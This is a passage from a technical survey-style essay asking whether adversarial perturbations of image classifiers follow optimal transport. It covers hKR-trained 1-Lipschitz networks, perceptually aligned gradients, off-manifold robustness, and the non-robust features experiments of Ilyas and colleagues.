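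The high cosines are less impressive on the pairs with one funnel, where every picture moves directly away from the same noise image. If the pictures' pixel values vary about as much as those of CIFAR-10 photographs, a score with the same gradient everywhere would reach a cosine of about 0.76 on these pairs, compared with 0.94 for the gradient penalty. A single direction fits less well with 16 funnels, so the 0.92 in the table is better evidence that the network learned how the direction changes from picture to picture.

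The exact pairing did worse than two of the networks, although it is by definition the optimal plan between the samples. In high dimensions, samples are so sparse that their optimal pairing rarely reflects the transport between the full distributions. With four funnels, the exact pairing's cosine fell from 0.56 in 8 dimensions to −0.28 in 64. So, as with attack lengths, an attack that points away from an image's partner in the training set doesn't rule out transport between the populations.

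### The method closest to transport-trained networks

One of the ten methods makes every weight matrix orthogonal and sorts the values between layers, much as Serrurier and colleagues do. The cosines below show how it compares with three of the others as the number of dimensions and funnels grows:

| Method | 8 dimensions, 4 funnels | 8 dimensions, 256 funnels | 128 dimensions, 4 funnels | 128 dimensions, 256 funnels |
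|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal layers with sorting | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Map and score learned together | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The orthogonal networks did best in 128 dimensions and did far better than spectral normalisation throughout. According to the reported errors, their gradients in 128 dimensions had a length of about 1. This supports the transport account, which requires a slope of 1 along every ray. The direction of the gradients was less accurate. A cosine of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of 22 degrees, but 0.61 corresponds to 52 degrees, and a step at that angle moves only 61% of its length in the true direction.

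These networks still differ from those of Serrurier and colleagues because they are small, fully connected and trained without a margin penalty. Korotin and colleagues left them out of the image tests because the method's inventors had no convolutional version available. They report a single run per setting, although they say that further runs mostly led to the same observations. They also don't know whether their funnels resemble real transport problems, and transport between two classes of photographs could be as simple as a few funnels or more complicated than 256.

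The same benchmark could settle much of the question if someone trained a convolutional network with the hKR loss on a pair of distributions with a known transport plan and compared the network's gradients with that plan.

### When the gradient does not exist

Even a perfectly trained network could fail to follow the transport map, because the proofs make assumptions that real training doesn't meet. For example, they assume the score has a gradient at the image. In the earlier two-point case, $-\max(0,x)$ had no gradient at 0, but we can instead choose the score $-x$, which is also optimal and has a gradient everywhere.

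*On the Existence of Optimal Transport Gradient for Learning Generative Models* (Houdard, Leclaire and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the gradient doesn't exist, whichever score is chosen. One distribution is a single point, and the other is split equally between two points. If the single point is at (0, 0) and the others are at (3, 0) and (0, 4), the plan has to send half of the mass to each, so the score must fall at the full rate in both directions. The gradient at (0, 0) would then have to equal both (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which is impossible.

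The hKR loss makes such splits more likely. Without the margin penalty, two classes with the same number of images always have an optimal plan that gives each image one partner. The penalty lets an image count more than once, so an image that is hard to classify can have several partners in different directions. Serrurier and colleagues define the partner as the one that receives the most mass, but choosing a partner this way doesn't create a gradient at an image that lacks one.

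Optimality on a finite training set fixes the score, up to an added constant, only at the training images and on the line segments between images that the transport plan pairs. A trained network has a gradient at almost every input, though, and attackers usually test it on new images, where optimality may not fix the score. Suppose the only training images are at (0, 0), with score 2, and at (4, 0), with score −2. At a new image (0, 1), an optimal 1-Lipschitz function could have any score from 1 to about 2.1, and its gradient could point in many directions. The network's score and gradient there depend on its architecture and training.

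A better reply is to treat the training images as samples from smooth distributions. The gradient then exists almost everywhere, and we need to know how well a network learns the transport between those distributions from samples. The cosines in the benchmark are the best evidence of this, because Korotin and colleagues added a little noise to the images so that their distribution would have a density.

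Houdard and colleagues propose another remedy, entropic regularisation, which penalises plans that concentrate their mass on few pairs. The gradient then exists and is a weighted average of the directions away from the possible partners. In the three-point example, it is (−0.5, −0.5), with length 0.71. It points away from somewhere between the two partners, and because it is shorter than 1, a single step of the usual size no longer reaches the nearest boundary point.

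### Finding the partner on the ray

As we saw, the gradient gives the direction of the partner but not the distance to it. Milne, Bilocq and Nachman (2022), in *A new method for determining Wasserstein 1 optimal transport maps*, prove that this problem can disappear in higher dimensions. Suppose the starting distribution has a density and the target lies on a smooth surface with at least two dimensions fewer than the space. Then the optimal map is unique, and the score determines it:

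$$T(x) = x - \alpha(x)\,\nabla f(x),$$

where $\alpha(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the lower end of its ray.

The proof works by counting dimensions. If a ray passes through an $m$-dimensional surface without ending there, we can describe any point on the ray with $m$ numbers for where the ray crosses the surface and one for the point's position along the ray. When $m+1$ is less than the dimension of the space, the set of all such points has zero volume, so a distribution with a density puts no mass on it. Almost every starting point therefore lies on a ray that ends at its partner.

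The theorem applies well to transport from noise to photographs, but not to transport between two classes of photographs. If photographs lie near low-dimensional surfaces, neither class has a density. Adding noise to one class would give it a density, but the map would then start from the noisy images. The formula also requires an exact score.

When scores are approximate, Milne and colleagues recover a map in repeated steps, usually with a newly trained score each time. Each step moves every point against the gradient by η, the estimated average distance to the target. If η is no larger than the distance to a point's partner, the step brings the point closer by η. Otherwise the point overshoots, but its distance to the partner grows by at most η. The distance between the distributions therefore shrinks if more than half of the points have partners at least η away.

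In the earlier example with one class at 1 and 5 and the other at −1 and −5, the average distance is 6. A step of 6 to the left moves 1 to −5 and 5 to −1, so the method reaches the other class in one step. This produces one of the two optimal pairings, although both have the same score.

Milne and colleagues report that the method works for several image tasks, including denoising and translating images from one type to another. This is the best reply to the objection about partners, because it shows that scores can guide data all the way to another distribution. But the method can correct errors along the way by training a new score after each step, while an attacker follows the gradient of one fixed classifier. The method's success therefore doesn't imply that a single transport-trained network contains the whole map.

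Short steps could still help test such a network. With an exact minimiser, the path from an image to its partner is straight, and the score falls by the length of each step. We can check both properties without knowing the partner. A path that bends or a score that falls too slowly would show where the network departs from the theory.

### How much the margin penalty changes the plan

The relaxed plan for the hKR loss can give some images more weight than they have in the original classes, depending on their scores. With two equally common classes, an image beyond the margin on the correct side keeps its original weight. An image inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary gets the maximum weight, $1+\lambda/2$ times the original. Only an image exactly on the margin can have a weight in between.

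Serrurier and colleagues used λ = 10 for cats and dogs, so an image can have at most six times its original weight. On ImageNet, where λ is 500, the loss for a single image gives a limit of 501 times. Their appendix gives the limit as $m+\lambda$ times the original weight, which is almost the same for ImageNet. If 1% of the images in a class had the maximum weight, they would make up about 6% of the plan's mass on that side for cats and dogs, but 84% with a limit of 501.

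With a large λ, the plan could therefore mostly connect small groups of images near the boundary, and it would no longer describe how to turn one original class into the other. This weakens the case for using partners as counterfactuals, which relied partly on a transport plan ending at the actual distribution of the other group.

The best reply to this objection is that no image can drop out of the plan, because its weight never falls below the original. Each image is still paired with a real image from the other class, and the gradient still points along the line between them. A nearby partner may even explain a decision better than a distant one. We can also measure the problem by counting the training images inside the margin. If every training image is safely beyond the margin, the original plan remains optimal and the objection no longer applies. This is unlikely on ImageNet, where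 the network misclassifies about a third of the test images, since a misclassified image always violates the margin for at least one class.

### The ImageNet loss has no transport proof

With 1,000 classes, Serrurier and colleagues weight each wrong class $k$ by

$$\sigma_k = \frac{e^{\alpha f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j\ne y} e^{\alpha f_j(x)}},$$

where $y$ is the correct class and α = 200 on ImageNet. If the scores of two wrong classes differ by 0.05, which is also the size of the margin, the higher one gets about 22,000 times as much weight. For most images, the loss therefore compares the correct class with only a few close rivals.

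The duality theorem doesn't cover weights that change with the scores. Serrurier and colleagues reply that the loss still separates each class from the rest and only reweights the opposing classes. To make this precise, we can freeze the weights at their final values. Each score then separates one class from a fixed mixture of images from the other classes, and the two-class argument applies as long as the relaxed plan can balance the mass on the two sides.

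However, a network trained with changing weights needn't minimise the frozen loss. Let $\bar f$ be the weighted average score of the wrong classes. If training also takes the gradient of the weights, the transport term's slope with respect to a wrong class's score is

$$\sigma_k\big(1+\alpha(f_k-\bar f)\big).$$

This is negative when $f_k$ is more than 0.005 below the average, so the term pushes that score up. With frozen weights, it would push the score down.

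This problem doesn't affect cats and dogs or the CelebA attributes, where every score comes from a two-class task. The altered faces were more convincing than the altered ImageNet pictures. We would expect this if the transport proofs matter, but it could also be because recognising a moustache is much easier than separating 1,000 classes.

### Transport to the attacked images

Another theorem, from *A Minimalist Approach for Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Asadulaev, Shutov and colleagues, 2023), seems to show that all small attacks are optimal transport, even without special training. Under the theorem, if no perturbation is longer than half the smallest distance between any two images in a dataset, optimal transport pairs each clean image with its own attacked version.

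Let $x_i'$ be the altered version of $x_i$, let ε be the largest perturbation size, and suppose that any two clean images are at least 2ε apart. For two different images,

$$\begin{aligned}
\|x_i-x_j'\| &\ge \|x_i-x_j\| - \|x_j-x_j'\| \\
&\ge 2\varepsilon-\varepsilon = \varepsilon \\
&\ge \|x_i-x_i'\|.
\end{aligned}$$

Every image is at least as close to its own altered version as to any other image's, so no other pairing can have a smaller total distance. Asadulaev and colleagues state the result for squared distances, but the same three-line proof works for plain distance.

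The proof doesn't use the classifier, its gradient or any labels, so it also applies to random noise and to perturbations that move images away from the other class. For example, if the positive points at 1 and 5, which are 4 apart, each move 2 to the right, the map from {1, 5} to {3, 7} is an optimal transport map, even though it moves them away from the negative points at −1 and −5.

This theorem differs from the transport account in its destination. Asadulaev and colleagues transport the clean images to wherever the attacker puts the attacked images. In the account of Serrurier and colleagues, the destination is the other class, possibly reweighted, so it depends on the data instead of the attacker. An attack on an ordinary network can easily be optimal transport in the first sense without pointing anywhere near the image's partner in the other class.

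Asadulaev and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They use the result to adapt a classifier to a new kind of data. They perturb labelled images from the new dataset until the classifier recognises them, learn a transport map from the originals to the perturbed versions, and apply this map to the unlabelled images. On one pair of digit datasets, this raised the accuracy of a standard transport method from 68.7% to 86.3%. Adapting the classifier this way only requires each image to stay matched to its own perturbed version.

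## Whether meaningful perturbations require transport training

Networks can produce readable perturbations without a transport loss. Adversarially trained networks do, as do networks that average their predictions over random noise. The altered faces made the transport account attractive because people could see what the attack had changed, but that readability doesn't support the account.

### Adversarially trained and smoothed networks

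Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the input gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The ordinary gradients looked like noise, while the others followed edges and other features that people notice. The researchers then ran PGD with much larger budgets than they had used in training. These are the L2 budgets:

| Dataset | Budget in training | Budget for the pictures |
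|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 |

The attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original images, but those on adversarially trained networks often produced images that looked like members of another class. Changes this large can alter an image's true class, so these images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. They show the result of following the gradient, as do the images Serrurier and colleagues made by moving ten times the distance to the boundary.

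Tsipras and colleagues also blended each original image with its altered version in different proportions, which gave a plausible sequence from one class to the other. The transport account predicts such a sequence, but they trained their networks without a transport loss. They conjecture that the effect is related to generative adversarial networks, because adversarial training and generative adversarial networks both train a network against an opponent.

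Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same effect to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They started from a blurry random image and ran PGD to raise one class score of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the results had an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. This score is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently, and they point out that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. Their method did much worse than BigGAN on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better).

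Their closest parallel to the altered faces is a classifier that they trained only to separate horses from zebras. By raising the score of the other class, they could turn a horse into a zebra or the reverse, although the dataset contained no matching pairs. This worked when the training attacks had an L2 budget. With an L∞ budget, the classifier seems to have associated horses with blue sky, and the translation failed. The gradient of a robust network may therefore lead to any cue that separates the classes in the data, including the background. (A transport plan could have the same problem, as with glasses and age.)

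Adversarial training isn't necessary either. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output with its average over noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+u)].$$

They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, without any attacks, and estimated the gradient of the smoothed network from 20 noisy copies at a time. Perturbations of L2 length 40 again resembled the target class. PGD tended to produce a single object when the noise was higher, and scattered parts of the object across the picture when it was lower. Even the better pictures often didn't form a coherent whole. One solar dish, for example, was made of several overlapping dishes.

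Smoothing also limits how steep a network is. If $f$ gives a probability between 0 and 1, the slope of the smoothed version can't exceed about $0.4/\sigma$. A defender of the transport account could therefore reply that readable perturbations may come from limited steepness, which transport-trained networks also have. But the defender would then be giving up the claim that the transport terms in the loss are responsible.

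### A meaningful direction can be far from the transport direction

An artificial dataset in the paper by Tsipras and colleagues shows that adversarial training need not lead a network to the transport direction. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. Its first value equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Suppose there are 10,000 further values, each with an average of 0.04 times the label and independent noise of standard deviation 1.

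Each of these weak values alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but a classifier that averages them all is almost always right. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.08 can reverse the mean of every weak value, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training against this attack gives a linear classifier that is 95% accurate with or without the attack. It does so by relying on the first value, so its gradient points along that value.

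The transport direction is the line between the class averages, which differ by 1.8 in the first value and by only 0.08 in each weak value. Over 10,000 weak values, these small differences add up to an L2 distance of 8, so transport moves inputs mainly through the weak values. The robust classifier's gradient is meaningful, but it is 77 degrees away from the transport direction.

The choice of norm causes much of this gap. Under an L2 budget of 1, an attacker can reduce the first value to zero, but a classifier that averages the weak values stays about 99.9% accurate. L2 adversarial training would therefore favour the weak values, which also dominate the L2 transport plan. So adversarial training can lead towards or away from the transport direction, depending on the data and the attack.

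### Robustness off the data manifold

Another explanation is based on the data manifold, the thin region of input space near which natural images lie. *MAGIC* (2022) mentions an earlier conjecture by Kim and colleagues that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to this region. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) developed the idea into a theory and tested it.

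At any image $x$ on the manifold, we can split a small change $u$ into two parts. One part lies in the tangent space, the flat surface that touches the manifold at $x$, and changes the image in a natural way. The other part, $u_{\text{off}}$, is perpendicular to the tangent space and leads away from natural images. Srinivas and colleagues measure off-manifold robustness by how much of the network's response to random noise comes from the second part:

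$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}.$$

If $\rho$ is small, moves away from the manifold hardly affect the output. Their first theorem connects this with the gradient. For very weak noise, the output changes by $\nabla f(x)^\top u$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. The same calculation for $u_{\text{off}}$ involves only the off-manifold part of the gradient, so

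$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla f(x)_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

In the earlier two-pixel example, the second value was zero in every image and the learned score was $x_1+10x_2$. The manifold is the line $x_2=0$, and $\rho$ is 100/101, so about 99% of the gradient's squared norm comes from the component perpendicular to the manifold. Removing the second weight makes $\rho$ zero.

The theorem gives two descriptions of the same property, so it can't explain why robust training produces it. For that, Srinivas and colleagues offer an argument about training. Suppose we add a penalty on the squared length of the gradient to the usual loss. Because the two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, the penalty splits into

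$$\lambda\|\nabla f(x)_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla f(x)_{\text{off}}\|^2.$$

A network needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing that slope too far causes errors. All the training images lie on the manifold, so training can remove the slope in other directions without reducing accuracy. This argument assumes that a network can adjust the two slopes separately, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

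### Why the gradient might ignore the background

Lying on the manifold isn't quite enough for a gradient to look meaningful, because changing a whale's background can also produce a natural image. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, the pixels that matter for the class, and a distractor, the rest. They argue that the gradient of the Bayes classifier contains only the signal. Its log-probability for class $i$ has the gradient

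$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

Each term on the right describes how to make the image more typical of some class. If the best way to change the background is the same for every class, that part cancels, because the probabilities $p(j\mid x)$ add up to 1.

However, the definition of a distractor is too weak for this proof, because it requires only that the distractor by itself be independent of the class. Suppose the class depends on whether two pixels have the same brightness. Neither pixel alone gives any information about the class, so either could count as a distractor, but the Bayes classifier needs both. The proof works if the distractor adds no information about the class once we know the signal. Srinivas and colleagues also note that datasets with many varied classes may have no distractor, since the background often helps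 to predict the class.

In one test, each MNIST digit had a letter "A" above or below it. An ordinary network already responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing or adversarial training, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They then measured how much random perturbations on and off the manifold changed the output.

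They also compared each network's gradient with the gradient of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's cleaned version of a noisy image, then

$$\nabla_x \log p(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

points towards more probable images. All three training methods went through the same stages as the strength increased:

| Regime | Response off the manifold | Response on the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion gradient |
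|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high, but falling | roughly constant | high | low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | low | roughly constant | high | highest |
| Excessive robustness | low | falling | falls steeply | falls again |

The last row suggests that more robustness does not always give more readable gradients. Networks trained on a small version of ImageNet showed the same rise and fall in similarity.

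The measurements are weaker evidence about the gradient's direction than the theorem suggests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 2,944 directions are perpendicular to a 128-dimensional tangent space, and a gradient in a random direction would have 96% of its squared length off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues describe perturbations of a fixed size, and a network that responds equally to on- and off-manifold perturbations of the same length also has a $\rho$ of 96%. For half of the gradient's squared length to lie on the manifold, the output must change about 4.8 times as much for on-manifold perturbations as for off-manifold ones. A network can therefore respond less to off-manifold noise while most of its gradient still points off the manifold.

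The comparison with the diffusion model has a similar limit. Srinivas and colleagues scored similarity with LPIPS, which compares how another network responds to two images and agrees well with human judgements, but doesn't measure the angle between two gradients. Also, the diffusion gradient is the direction that makes an image more probable, which differs from both the Bayes classifier's gradient and the direction to another class. The results are good evidence that robust gradients look like natural image structure, but they don't establish where an attack would end up.

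### What off-manifold robustness and transport predict

The off-manifold explanation requires the gradient to lie near the tangent space, which leaves many possible directions, while the transport account requires it to lie along the line from the image to its partner. If that line lies in the tangent space, the same gradient can satisfy both explanations.

On a curved manifold, following the transport plan can conflict with keeping gradients in the tangent space. Suppose all images lie on a circle and an image's partner is a quarter of the way round. The straight line between them makes an angle of 45 degrees with the tangent, so an exact minimiser of the transport loss has half of its squared gradient norm off the manifold, which is another instance of the cross-fade problem. A network whose gradients lay entirely in the tangent space couldn't be following that transport plan.

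The predictions about excessive robustness also differ. Srinivas and colleagues expect gradients to become less readable once training makes a network too insensitive along the manifold, at about the point where accuracy drops. But the proof that the gradient points to the partner also applies to the pure dual, which is inaccurate. If we reduced the weight λ of the margin penalty in a 1-Lipschitz network, accuracy could fall while the gradient of an exact minimiser still pointed to a partner. If gradients stayed readable after accuracy fell, that would favour transport, although we would need to check that the optimiser had come close to the minimum.

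Accuracy alone doesn't reliably show which robustness regime a network is in. The ImageNet network behind Santurkar and colleagues' best-known pictures was only 45% accurate, far below an ordinary ResNet-50. That may have been close to the best accuracy the method could achieve at that level of robustness. Alternatively, the network may already have been too robust by the standard of Srinivas and colleagues and still produced convincing objects.

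### Ordinary losses can become transport losses

The contrast between transport training and other training is less sharp for 1-Lipschitz networks. Béthune and colleagues show that cross-entropy has a setting, the temperature τ, that moves it towards the transport objective. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau = \log\big(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big) = \log 2 - \frac{\tau}{2}\,y f(x) + O(\tau^2 f(x)^2).$$

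When τ is small, the first two terms dominate, and minimising the loss is almost the same as maximising the average of $yf(x)$. If the classes are equally common, this is the dual transport problem.

Suppose two images have scores of magnitude 1, but only one is classified correctly. At τ = 0.1, the loss gradient is only 1.1 times as large for the misclassified image as for the other. Improving a correct score therefore reduces the loss almost as much as fixing a mistake, which is why the pure dual tolerates errors. At τ = 10, the ratio is about 22,000, so the loss depends mainly on misclassified images and those barely classified correctly.

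The margin penalty has the same property. If the margin $m$ is larger than any score, $\max(0, m-yf(x))$ is $m-yf(x)$, and minimising it again maximises the average of $yf(x)$. The hKR loss is the dual when λ is zero and behaves like the margin penalty alone when λ is very large.

Béthune and colleagues varied these settings in small 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. With each of the three losses, greater robustness came with lower accuracy, and the results for all three formed a common frontier. One of the networks reached 88.2% accuracy with well-chosen settings, so they attribute part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to the usual choice of τ = 1.

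Changing τ has no such lasting effect on an unconstrained network, because the network can scale up its own scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit if training drives its cross-entropy towards zero. They describe ordinary training as roughly equivalent to training a 1-Lipschitz network with an unlimited τ, which is the opposite extreme from transport.

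This complicates the earlier comparison of losses on eyeglasses, because training a 1-Lipschitz network with cross-entropy may still involve some transport training. How much depends on τ and the range of the network's scores.

### Readable images from ordinary classifiers

An ordinary classifier can yield readable pictures if we change how we search for the perturbation instead of changing the network. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) write the perturbation as a sum of images at several resolutions, each enlarged to full size, and adjust them together to raise the score of a chosen class. They report that the results look meaningful to people, while a search over individual pixels usually gives noise. The method also works on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text.

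One pixel in a layer that is eight times coarser controls a block of 64 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. If those gradients all have the same small value $g$, the sum is $64g$. If they instead vary randomly around zero with typical size $g$, the sum is usually around $8g$. The coarse layers therefore help by strengthening patterns that are consistent over large areas, which makes the perturbation smoother. But smoothness alone doesn't produce a recognisable object, so the classifier must contain information about the object's shape.

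*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), a follow-up, relates the method to earlier attempts to reconstruct images from a classifier's internal values, which also recovered some information about appearance, but with limited quality. Noisy attacks on an ordinary network show what the shortest path across the boundary looks like, and that path may use very little of what the network has learned. If the network contains information about appearance, these attacks don't prove that it has learned only meaningless detail.

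Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used several resolutions as a defence. Their network receives four versions of each CIFAR image, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise and shifts, and combines predictions from several of its layers. They proposed that if attacks on a model typically look meaningful, the model will also be robust. They reported that, without adversarial training, their approach reached accuracies under attack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

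Later tests contradicted the claim of robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and attacked 100 test images at an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard test suite | 61.8% | 47.9% |
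| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD adapted to the defence | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The random changes and the rule for combining the layers had hidden the useful gradient from the standard attacks. Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of the defence that averaged the layers' predictions, and they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They then tested the resulting images on the real defence. These figures are from their corrected evaluation, as an earlier version had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large.

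Some of the successful perturbations were readable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others weren't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that readable gradients don't guarantee robustness. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the networks became more robust as alignment improved. The two results are compatible, because training for readable gradients can improve robustness even if some networks with readable gradients aren't robust. Readability occurs without transport training and even without much robustness, so it is weak evidence for either.

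### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test this directly, we could train one 1-Lipschitz architecture with several losses on two distributions whose transport plan we know. The losses should include the pure dual, hKR, and cross-entropy at low and high temperatures. The networks should be equally robust, so that attacks on them have similar lengths. We could then measure the angle between each gradient and the true transport direction, and the share of the gradient that lies off the manifold.

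If the transport terms matter, the hKR network should follow the known transport direction more closely than an equally robust network trained with high-temperature cross-entropy. If off-manifold robustness is enough, both networks should have small off-manifold gradients, and neither has to follow the transport direction. Low-temperature cross-entropy should behave like the dual, so including it would test whether the training works as the theory predicts.

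The choice of data matters because classifiers trained with different losses may be nearly the same once they are equally robust. The earlier example with three values avoids part of this problem. Its transport direction is 84 degrees from the shortest attack on the most accurate classifier, and both lie in the plane that contains all the data. A gradient could therefore lie entirely on the manifold and still be almost perpendicular to the transport direction. A second test could use the image pairs from Korotin and colleagues' benchmark.

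Parts of this experiment have been done. Béthune and colleagues and Serrurier and colleagues each compared losses within one architecture, and Korotin and colleagues compared the gradients of transport solvers against a known transport plan. None of the three studies combines equal robustness, several classification losses and a known transport direction.

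## Whether small perturbations carry information about the other class

A perturbation that looks like noise to people may still contain patterns that predict the class. People may even pick up some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did much better than chance on most of them. A more direct test is to train a new network on perturbed images and see whether it learns anything that helps it classify ordinary ones.

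### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran this test on CIFAR-10 in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. Give every training image the label of the next class in the list, so that cats become "deer" and dogs become "frogs".
3. Use PGD to push each image towards its new label, with an L2 budget of 0.5 (about 2/255 per value if spread evenly).
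4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, every picture in the new training set looks mislabelled. Anyone who learned from what they could see would call a cat a deer and get every test image wrong. But the new network got 43.7% right. It did better still when the new labels were random:

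| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, label of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, guessing would be right about 10% of the time. In the next-class version, only 16.2% of the network's answers matched the shifted labels, so it relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible pictures. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, with 5.8% of the new network's answers correct and 65.5% matching the shifted labels. These perturbations were usually too small to change the adversarially trained network's decision, and the new network learned mainly from the visible pictures.

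Ilyas and colleagues infer that photographs contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They also tried to remove these features from the training set. For each training image, they took a randomly chosen image and changed it until its activations in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the training image. They then gave it the training image's label. Ordinary training on the resulting images gave 85.4% accuracy without attacks and 48.2% under L2 attacks of size 0.25, compared with 4.5% under the same attacks after ordinary training on the original images. Since only the images had changed, some of the vulnerability must come from the data.

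### How a faint pattern can outweigh a picture

A two-class linear classifier is enough to reproduce the random-label result. For every image, its best L2 perturbation is the same pattern $p$ towards the positive class and $-p$ towards the negative class. Suppose $p$ has length 0.5, and we give 50,000 images random labels and perturb each image towards its label. Because the labels are unrelated to the original images, those images nearly cancel when we subtract one group's average from the other's. If each of the 3,072 values has a standard deviation of 0.25, the two averages differ by $2p$, which has length 1, plus a remainder of length about 0.12. A new classifier that compares an image with these two averages therefore recovers $p$ almost exactly.

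$p$ may not help on unaltered images. If the first classifier relied on a value that is zero in every photograph, the perturbations would mostly change that value, and the new classifier would learn nothing useful. High accuracy on real images is therefore evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that actually predict the class.

With next-class labels, the pictures don't average out, so the new network has to rely more on the faint pattern than on the visible one. It will if the faint pattern is more reliable, like the fragile second value in the earlier three-value example.

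### What counts as a feature

In the formal definition, a feature is any function $f$ that gives each image a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is also positive, where $\delta$ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

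This definition is too broad. The score $x_1+10x_2$ from the two-pixel example counts as a non-robust feature, although it is fragile only because of $x_2$, which doesn't help predict the class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures but argue that their experiment rules them out. An attack on this score would mainly change $x_2$, and a network trained on next-class labels would learn either the useless $x_2$ or a link between $x_1$ and the wrong class, neither of which would help on real images.

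The random-label experiment has another weakness. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift the feature slightly towards the new label, and when labels are random, no other correlation between robust features and labels outweighs that shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the perturbed images. With random labels it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features could account for a good part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the result for Restricted ImageNet.) With next-class labels it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% from the next-class experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

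In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace proposes that the new network simply copies the first one, because it is trained on the labels the first network would give. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the experiment also works with different architectures, so the new network isn't copying weights. They add that it may be copying features, but that this would help on real images only if the features were useful. The linear case supports this reply.

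### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network without containing useful features. He trained a target network $f$ and ten more networks $f_i$ of the same kind from different random starting weights. He then searched for perturbations that minimise

$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y),$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $t$ is the attacker's chosen class. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other ten networks correct. He tested the perturbations on a newly trained network, then repeated the experiment with next-class labels. The budgets were 8/255 in L∞ and 2.5 in L2:

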